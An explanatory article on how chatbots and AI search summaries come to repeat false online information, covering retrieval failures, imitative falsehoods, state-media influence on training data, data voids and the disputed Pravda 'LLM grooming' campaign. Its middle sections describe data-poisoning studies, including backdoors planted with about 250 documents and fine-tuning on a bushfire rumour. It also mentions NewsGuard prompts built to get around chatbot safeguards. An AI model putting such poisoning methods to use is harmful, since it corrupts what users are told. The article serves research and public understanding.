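# How chatbots come to cite false online information, and what this does to public belief

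## How a chatbot produces an answer with sources

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer questions in prose, and many of their answers now link to web pages. Search engines may also show an AI summary, a generated answer placed above the usual list of links. Google calls its version AI Overviews. All these systems use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their answers draw on that training text and, in most current products, on pages that the system looks up when someone asks a question. Anyone can publish on the web, so some of the pages behind these answers contain false claims, and the system can repeat them in an answer that looks well sourced.

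### Training and the cutoff

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the web. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. The training process then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the parameters hold a great deal of grammar, style and fact. The model can recite some passages that recurred often in the training text, but it does not store the pages themselves or keep a reliable record of where a fact came from. Further training on sample conversations and on ratings of answers turns the model into a chatbot.

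In the prediction step, a model favors likely text, including false sentences that many websites repeat. Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that plausible falsehoods will therefore persist as long as models work by predicting the next word, even if newer versions produce fewer of them.

A model's training text is collected up to a date called the training cutoff. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5 on its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and its *Claude Fable 5* page gives the release date as 9 June 2026. The model's newest training text was therefore more than four months old at release. Anthropic does not plan to retire the model before June 2027, when that text will be more than sixteen months old.

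Without search, a model can answer only from what it learned before its training cutoff. Asked about a later event, it may say it has no information, or it may generate something that sounds right. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much search helps. On each of fourteen days in February 2026, they had a language model write questions from that day's BBC News articles in six languages, then put them to six commercial chatbots as multiple-choice questions with five options. In the comparison with and without search, the chatbots answered 89–97% of questions correctly with search and 51–61% without it. Random guessing would score 20%, so older knowledge helps somewhat in answering questions about today's news. The multiple-choice format also raised the scores. In a one-day check, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%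 when the researchers removed the answer options.

### From question to linked answer

Retrieval means looking up web pages or other documents when a user asks a question, so that the model can answer from them. It doesn't change the model. The system adds the retrieved text to the model's input alongside the question, and the model produces an answer by predicting what text comes next. Companies keep the details private and products differ, but the basic steps are similar.

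Suppose the council of Port Ellery, a small coastal town, replaces an old ambulance with a new one, and both the council's minutes and a short item in the county newspaper record the purchase. A website calling itself the Port Ellery Courier falsely reports that the mayor sold the town's only ambulance to pay for a statue. Someone who has seen the Courier's story on social media asks a chatbot, "Why did the mayor of Port Ellery sell the ambulance?" The question contains a false premise, an untrue assumption.

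The answer depends first on whether the system searches. If the Courier published its story after the training cutoff, the model cannot have learned it in training. But the question already contains the claim, and a model that accepts it may invent a motive for a sale that never happened. The model may instead challenge the premise, which is the earliest point at which the error can be caught.

If the system does search, the model rewrites the question as one or more search queries. Their wording strongly affects which sources the search finds, though the person asking may never look at it. "Port Ellery mayor sells ambulance" contains the false premise and will match the Courier's headline almost word for word, while "Port Ellery council ambulance" is more likely to turn up the minutes.

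The search engine then returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. The falsehood enters at this step if the Courier ranks high. It may well rank high, because a small town can be a data void, a subject on which little reliable material exists online. If the county newspaper quotes the rumour in one sentence and denies it in the next, a snippet that stops after the first sentence can also make the newspaper appear to confirm the rumour.

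Next, the system opens some of the pages. The full text of the county newspaper's item would correct the impression left by its snippet, and the Courier's site might show signs that it is unreliable, such as forty stories from the same morning or no named staff. But some publishers, including the BBC, block AI companies' programs from their pages. Suzgun and colleagues found that three of the six chatbots they tested almost never cited the BBC, although every question came from a BBC article. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it and still got 90% of the questions right, so the same facts must usually have been available elsewhere. News from Port Ellery may not be reported anywhere else, so if the county newspaper blocks the chatbot and the Courier does not, the chatbot could be left with only the false account.

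The model writes the answer with the retrieved pages in its input. It can repeat the Courier's story, report that the story conflicts with the minutes, or correct the premise. Either the model adds links as it writes, by generating markers that point to retrieved pages, or separate software adds them afterwards, by matching finished sentences to pages. Both methods can attach the wrong page. Readers can still catch the falsehood if they follow the link and the page behind it is reliable.

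On ordinary news questions, most failures happen early in this sequence. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search brought back little or nothing relevant | 38.8% |
| The search brought back a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| The model overrode the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs | 8.2% |
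| The model had the correct page and misread it | 3.3% |
| Other causes, such as a badly formatted answer or a fact pinned on the wrong person | 17.0% |

One question, for instance, came from a BBC Hindi article that put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners. The search returned English-language pages that gave 10–12%, so the answer matched its source but contradicted the article. The sorting is rough, since three language models did it by majority vote and agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of cases. The questions also concerned genuine news from a well-indexed outlet, so they show how often a chatbot misses the right page, not how often it is misled by a planted one.

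Search engines produce AI summaries through much the same steps, except that the user typed a search and did not ask for a written answer. Google's AI Overviews do not appear for certain news searches, particularly on breaking stories, where Google displays a row of press reports instead, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the annual Digital News Report from Oxford's Reuters Institute. The overviews do appear for background questions about the same events.

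### Four errors that look alike

A chatbot's answer can be wrong for at least four different reasons, but many writers call every wrong answer a "hallucination". Shao uses the word for any output that seems plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information. That definition is too broad for tracing where a falsehood came from.

The chatbot can repeat a false source. For example, it answers that the mayor sold the ambulance and links to the Courier, where the claim appears. This is a supported claim, meaning that the cited page backs it up, but it is still false. Google's AI Overview made this error in February 2025, when it presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Shao counts the case as a hallucination, but a human satirist invented the bees.

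The chatbot can also invent a fact. The answer adds that the ambulance sold for $85,000, a figure that appears on none of the retrieved pages. Such errors can cause harm. Shao mentions a customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misled about bereavement fares, which led to a legal ruling.

A chatbot can also invent a source. For example, it might cite an article headlined "Mayor defends ambulance sale" that no newspaper published. Court filings have contained invented citations like this. Retrieval should make them rarer, because the system can copy web addresses from its search results instead of generating them from memory.

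The remaining error is citing a real page that does not support the claim. For example, a chatbot might say that the mayor sold the ambulance and link to the council's minutes, which record a purchase. This can also happen when the claim is true, as when the chatbot correctly reports the new ambulance but links to the town's tourism page.

A reader who clicks the links will discover that the article is missing and the minutes are irrelevant, but clicking through to the Courier will only turn up the same false story. These errors also need different fixes. Training a model to stick closely to its sources should reduce the number of invented prices, but it does nothing about a false page that the model reproduces accurately.

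Intent is a separate question from all of these. Shao defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause, and disinformation more narrowly as intentional falsehoods. If the Courier's owner made up the ambulance story to damage the mayor, the article is disinformation. A resident who believes it and passes it on spreads misinformation, as does the chatbot, which does not aim to deceive anyone. The chatbot's answer reads the same whether the original author was lying, joking or careless. Researchers can often show that a page is false long before they can show why somebody wrote it.

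### How many people get answers this way

Only a minority of Americans get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026) reports on a late August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In the survey, 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% said they never do. Only 1% prefer to get their news that way. Of those who ever use chatbots for news, 57% think they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes.

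Internationally, the Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% between the 2025 and 2026 editions of its survey. The figure was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The trade publication Press Gazette noted that the same survey recorded no rise in the United States or Britain. Pew, by contrast, found an increase, but it asked about use "at least sometimes", which is a looser test than weekly use, and it ran its survey after the Reuters Institute had published in June.

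AI summaries in search results reach far more people, most of whom never set out to consult a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults in Pew's August survey came across them at least sometimes and 59% often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy adds that the rise may partly reflect people noticing them more. Fewer people read them; in February, 60% said they did, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). People outside the United States also see these summaries. In a nine-country survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 57% had seen or used AI answers in search during the previous week.

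Some of this use is fact-checking. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, which is roughly 3% of everyone surveyed. More people use search engines. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans get news from them at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. Someone who doubts the ambulance story and looks it up may therefore see an AI summary before any newspaper.

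*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study from the British government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 adults and found that the equivalent of 13% of eligible UK voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reported that 8% of US adults had asked chatbots about the 2026 elections.

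General fact-finding is more common than any of these political uses. Simon reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, though the figures for the earlier years cover only six of the nine countries. Across all nine, 75% of those who had asked it factual questions trusted the answers.

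## Falsehoods learned in training

If many people repeated a falsehood before a model's training cutoff, the model can pass it on to somebody who never saw it online, often with no link to show where it came from. Searching the web does not always prevent this, because the model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the pages it finds.

### Imitating common errors

Some wrong answers come from learning too little. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 (the correct answer is 152,643). *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) describes a different failure, in which the model has learned its training text well. Many people write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model that predicts what people write should give that sentence a high probability. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood,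 a false answer that is likely given the training text. A bigger model should get better at multiplication, but also at this kind of imitation.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions about subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. About half of the set excluded any question that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the test was hard for that model by design. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Because "No comment" counted as truthful, a more telling figure is the share of answers that were both false and informative, which was 42% for GPT-3 and 6% for the participant.

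Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues also tried questions with the same grammar but no misconception behind them. Larger models did better on those, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the errors, rather than the phrasing.

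These scores are out of date. The version of GPT-3 tested only predicted text and lacked the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Lin and colleagues recommended something similar to that further training, with goals other than imitating the web. Models released soon after the test scored better, though still far below the human participant. The questions have also been public since 2021, so a recent model may have learned the answers in training, and a high score today would prove little. The first stage of training still rewards common falsehoods, and developers rely on the later stages to counteract this.

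Even in the first stage, models do not always adopt the most frequent answer. Web text constantly contradicts itself, yet models trained on it tend to favour the correct answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) proposes that this happens because correct answers follow from the question by a rule that the model can learn once and reuse, while careless mistakes follow no rule and are harder to predict. But a coherent set of false answers also follows a rule, so training would not filter it out. The supporting experiments used models far smaller than the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the alternatives were random errors, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct answer 59% of the time, and models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance.

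The surrounding page offers another cue. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false statements cluster within articles in a collection of labelled news. About 2% of the events with a definite label were false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict a page better if it tracks whether earlier statements on it were false. The labels record whether an article treats an event as having happened, which is only a rough stand-in for whether the article is reliable.

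Neither cue helps much against a falsehood that people copy faithfully. If forty websites reprint the Port Ellery Courier's ambulance story, every copy gives the same false account, and many may appear on otherwise accurate pages. Some copies may be chatbot answers that people have posted online.

### State media in the training data

Governments that control the press produce large amounts of consistent text, which other websites copy. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) uses six studies, five of them about China, to trace such text into chatbots.

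Companies do not disclose exactly what they train on, so the first study examined CulturaX, an open collection drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The team searched its 189 million Chinese documents for long stretches of wording shared with either 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts or 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, or 12 times as many under a fairer comparison that also matches Wikipedia by wording. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

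Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest of the text had spread elsewhere, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of it.

Models can recite text that recurred often in training, so Waight and colleagues used the second study to test whether commercial models had memorised wording from Chinese state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases common on the Chinese web in general. Their training data therefore probably included state media text, but memorising a phrase does not necessarily change a model's answers about politics.

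The third study tested that step directly. The team took Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training text, and continued its training on Chinese documents of three kinds. They then asked each version political questions in Chinese, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After just 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also raised the figure, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the versions answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" as follows:

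| Extra training text | Answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news on similar topics | No, it is a hybrid system |
| Government-scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The researchers controlled the training text, so they can say that it caused the change in this model. It is less certain that the effect would be as strong in a commercial model, because Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese articles last, and text that comes late in training probably has more influence. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in Japanese and Korean, which share some word fragments with Chinese.

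Outsiders cannot alter the training of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues used that dependence to look for the same influence in them. In the fourth study, they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which was which. On questions about China, the assistants picked the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. With GPT-4o and Claude models as judges, three more commercial models showed the same gap, and each company's larger model showed a larger gap than its smaller one. The fifth study used questions that real users had written about Xi or the Communist Party and found similar results.

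These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason, since Chinese text produced without any official involvement may also be more favorable to China than English text is. The Llama experiment makes the state-media explanation more plausible, because scripted news had a larger effect there than ordinary Chinese web pages or other state-controlled news.

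The sixth study looked beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from the others in many ways. But the pattern persisted when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. It did not appear in questions about the United States or China, so it is not just a tendency to answer more positively in certain languages.

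Most of the models in these audits are now old, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies on newer ones and published the results on a companion website. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed state-media phrases far more often than the older ones had. Across 38 countries, answers tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

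The six studies are good evidence that the supply of text shapes what models say, but only indirect evidence about false claims. The judges in these studies chose the answer that reflected better on a government, and nobody checked either answer for errors. An answer can favour a government without saying anything false, by leaving things out or choosing a generous word.

Accurate information can enter models in the same way. In a smaller analysis of vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies also influence models. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. They also think state media have so far influenced models unintentionally, whereas the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites,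 is suspected of trying to do so deliberately.

### How little text it takes

Researchers call the deliberate corruption of training text "data poisoning". In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) write that this can happen through content on third-party web pages, and stress that it matters how much of that content survives developers' filtering.

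The best-known result on quantity is that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish.

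The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, which did not protect them even though the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model would mean an impractical volume.

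Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on absolute numbers when the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. They did not test whether 250 documents can make a model assert a false claim. Anthropic describes the experiments as covering simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours.

The difference matters because no other training text shows what should follow an invented trigger phrase. Thousands of accurate pages contradict a false claim about a famous person, so 250 documents might make no difference. Far fewer might be enough for a false claim about a small town's ambulance, which almost no other pages would contradict. Neither guess follows from the backdoor experiments. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching behaviour.

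Alber and colleagues compared poisoned medical models with unpoisoned ones in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). Clinicians judged how harmful the models' passages were without knowing which model had produced them. This method can catch harm that a question about one altered fact would miss.

### Losing the number, keeping the story

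Another experiment used a real rumour. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had announced legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained a copy of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on the misleading posts. For comparison, they trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then asked all the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

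The copies trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Most of the requests did not mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13. Searching for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

Tian and Rizoiu then rewrote the posts to vary the number and the wording separately:

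| Wording in the posts | Number in the posts | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| "Arrests for arson" | 183 | 66.7% |
| "Arrests for arson" | 24 | 58.3% |
| Charges over deliberately lit fires | 183 | 0% |
| Charges over deliberately lit fires | 24 | 0% |

The inaccurate wording led models to repeat the false story, and it was almost as effective with the correct number as with the inflated one. When the wording was accurate and only the number was inflated, models often repeated 183 but never described the charges as arson arrests.

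With further training, the models repeated the exact false figure less often, but their answers did not become more accurate. Asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, the models trained on the false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early point and in 3 of 48 by the end. Most of the numbers that replaced it were also too high. The researchers checked each reply against two cut-offs, 50 and 100, both above the true figure of 24. Replies were above the cut-off in 78 of 96 checks at the early point and in 86 of 96 at the end. Some of this was drift unrelated to the rumour, since models trained on neutral text were wrong in 68 of 96 checks.

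The false posts made up 1.76% of the text in this extra round of training, far more than any local rumour's share of the web. The results also varied between the three runs on the false posts. Of the 12 answers from each run, 5, 2 and 8 included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. The experiment shows what a model can retain from false text, but it did not measure how often commercial models pick up a rumour like this one.

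A false answer to a direct question may also have little effect on what a model does next. In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then tested them in a guessing game. In each round, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. On direct questions, the models favoured the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital in only 2.7–21.3% of rounds, which was 1.7–14.4 percentage points more than for models trained on the true capitals. The rule allows for one wrong answer, but that does not explain the whole gap, because the smallest model favoured the false side on only 42.4% of the single questions that separated the true capital from the false one.

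Removing the false capitals was harder than teaching them. Extra training that left out the affected countries did not remove them, and in one set of models they rose from 121 to 146 of 165 answers. Training on the true capitals restored the correct direct answers. But where the false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the corrected models still picked the right city in only 10.8% of rounds, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction. Models that had seen the false statements alongside the true ones, as usually happens on the web, scored 82.7% after correction.

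### Fact-checks as training data

Models can also learn from text that corrects falsehoods. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* describes an audit that asked four leading models a fixed set of questions about 63 fabricated stories from eight documented influence operations, then graded the answers. The models rejected the fabrications in 81% of their 2,268 responses and repeated them in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true.

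The models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of the stories that none had. Some of that gap may have other causes, because fact-checkers tend to pick stories that have already attracted attention, and newspapers and researchers may have debunked the same ones. When a correction had appeared in time for a model's training, the model tended to repeat its specific vocabulary. This is some evidence that the fact-checks themselves matter, although the audit describes this part of its analysis as exploratory.

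The bushfire experiment supports the same conclusion under more controlled conditions, since the corrected posts rarely led to false claims of arson arrests. It also suggests that a correction should replace the false account, not just the number. A fact-check saying that police had arrested 24 arsonists, not 183, would correct the figure but leave the false account intact.

Fact-checkers cannot cover everything. A national rumour may get several published corrections, but the only correction of the ambulance story might be one sentence in the county newspaper, and that sentence may be missing from a model's training data.

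## How false pages get into the search results

A chatbot that searches the web answers from a handful of pages, and those pages limit what it can get right. The model may detect that a page looks unreliable, or may have learned something in training that contradicts it, but it cannot quote a correction that the search did not return. Failed searches were the main cause of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues sorted, which came from questions about genuine news. When a claim is false, a search can fail in a worse way by returning only pages that support it.

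Ordinary search engines have the same weakness. In the experiment behind NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned websites about as often as search engines listed them. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who sees only blogs and fringe forums in a list of results, with no reputable source among them, has reason to be suspicious. When a chatbot turns the same pages into a fluent paragraph, the lack of reputable sources is harder to see.

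### Data voids

New false claims usually start in a data void, where a search finds little reliable material, because nobody publishes a denial before the claim is made. The Port Ellery council's minutes record the purchase of an ambulance, but no document records that the mayor did not sell the old one to pay for a statue. On the day the Courier publishes its story, no other page on the web matches a search for the mayor, the ambulance and the statue. If the county newspaper prints its denial four days later, chatbots that search for the story in the meantime can find only the Courier's version. Even then, the search engine has to index the denial and rank it near the Courier's story.

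*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that after Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed the strike had killed a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen who was training Ukrainian forces. The name had previously been associated only with an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant, so almost no other pages competed with the false story in search results. The Danish military said that several of its employees had that name, but that none was an F-16 instructor. Several chatbots, including Meta's, nevertheless repeated the story as fact. In the same series of tests, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified the massacre in Bucha, which newspapers had covered extensively in many languages, as a Russian atrocity.

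A void can also exist around a particular wording. Guerra and colleagues draw on research by Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who described the problem in ordinary search engines. In 2018, for example, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially returned separate sets of pages about the same scandal. Other voids form around terms that reliable writers no longer use, or around conspiracy theories that no serious source has answered.

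To test how chatbots answer questions about a void, a subject with almost no information online, Guerra and colleagues made up 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, and published a single web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. Material from the page, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of the tests, or 42% when pages that search engines were unlikely to have found were excluded. Only 27% of the answers that used or cited the invented material included a warning about it. Wording the questions sceptically helped slightly at most. Because the questions named the invented subjects, the experiment doesn't show how often people ask about voids.

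Two other studies link chatbot errors on real political subjects to a scarcity of reliable coverage. NPR reported on a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked only at subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. On these, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from pro-Kremlin sites in about 70% of the 128 relevant answers from each model. Because this figure includes claims that are contested but not necessarily false, and covers only subjects chosen for their lack of coverage, it is a poor guide to how chatbots perform in general. The result does suggest that models which handle famous falsehoods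 well can still do badly on obscure ones.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Some data voids may fill up by accident, but governments and others can also publish false material aimed at chatbots. Publishing large amounts of material to influence what language models say is called LLM grooming. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages.

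In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, sets out the case that the network is deliberately grooming chatbots. By one estimate, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The argument is that with so few human readers, the articles are probably meant for search engines and AI companies' programs. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting of Russian officials in January 2025 that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but the French agency that investigated the network identified its operator as a company in Russian-occupied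 Crimea, not Dougan.

To measure the effect, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Analysts asked about each story in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question with a false premise, and as a request designed to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false story, 48.22% corrected it and 18.22% did neither. When analysts asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Zelensky had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine.

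The widely known figure of one-third does not measure the Pravda network's own influence. The Pravda sites copy their stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claims in the original sources. Only 56 of the 450 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation and cited other propaganda outlets instead. Sadeghi concludes that the real problem is how widely a story has spread, but the same result suggests that the chatbots did not need the Pravda network to find these stories. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells AI companies data for blocking such claims.

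*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. On one day in April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each prompt four times in each city because chatbots can answer the same question differently. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other answers with Pravda links rejected the claim or called it unverified, though about a third of them presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

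The links came only from prompts about obscure details:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers linking to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five narrow claims taken from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 |
| Five narrow claims matching Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if flooding the web had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts. They appeared only where better sources were scarce, which suggests that data voids were the cause. But the zero in the last row is weak evidence because it comes from just three broad prompts. Data voids also explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Copilot produced almost all the links, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, so most of the false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. The researchers could not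 rule out that the chatbots had made up some of the false answers.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found even less of the Pravda network. It examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and found only two links to the network. About 18% of the answers cited a source attributable to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a site with links to Russian intelligence. The study did not count false claims, and an answer that cites RT does not necessarily contain one.

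*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) examined the sources cited by four assistants. Most were credible, but on Russia and Ukraine the assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them connected to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network.

### Why the results differ

The choice of prompts explains part of the gap between one-third and 5%. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were meant to produce misinformation, so they better reflect how a chatbot responds to someone who wants a false story than what an ordinary user sees. Maristany de las Casas measured the effect of wording within a single study. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted questions, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. If repetition of false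 claims rose in the same proportion, wording alone would roughly double the rate, which is not enough to explain the whole gap.

Differences in scoring probably explain some of the rest. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the false claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed the claim. The two tests also used different chatbots and mostly different claims. NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or name the chatbots behind each result, so outsiders cannot work out how much each difference mattered.

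The results are closer when both teams count links to Pravda sites on similar prompts. On the five claims borrowed from NewsGuard, 9% of the Manchester and Bern team's answers linked to a Pravda site, compared with 12% in NewsGuard's own test. The teams disagree more about how to classify an answer that mentions a Pravda page than about how often those pages appear.

Broader definitions produce much higher figures. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that major AI systems cite propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most answers about international conflicts. This figure includes answers that cite an aligned outlet but contain nothing false.

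The largest recent study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), supports the lower estimates. It reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier research suggested, even when asked about stories the Kremlin is promoting. When the chatbots do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to tests that used few models and few questions. The same criticism applies to the reassuring study with 13 prompts.

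### Telling grooming from scarcity

Grooming and data voids can overlap, because a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that the Pravda network targets voids, since it copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

The two explanations make different predictions about the effect of extra copies. If flooding works, chatbots should repeat a claim more often when more copies of it exist, even if reliable coverage is plentiful. If scarcity matters most, a single page should be enough where reliable coverage is lacking, while thousands of copies should make little difference where it is plentiful. Researchers could test this by comparing claims with similar amounts of reliable coverage but different numbers of copies, then asking chatbots the same questions again after fact-checkers have published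 corrections. If scarcity was the cause, the false answers should become much rarer once the search can find a correction.

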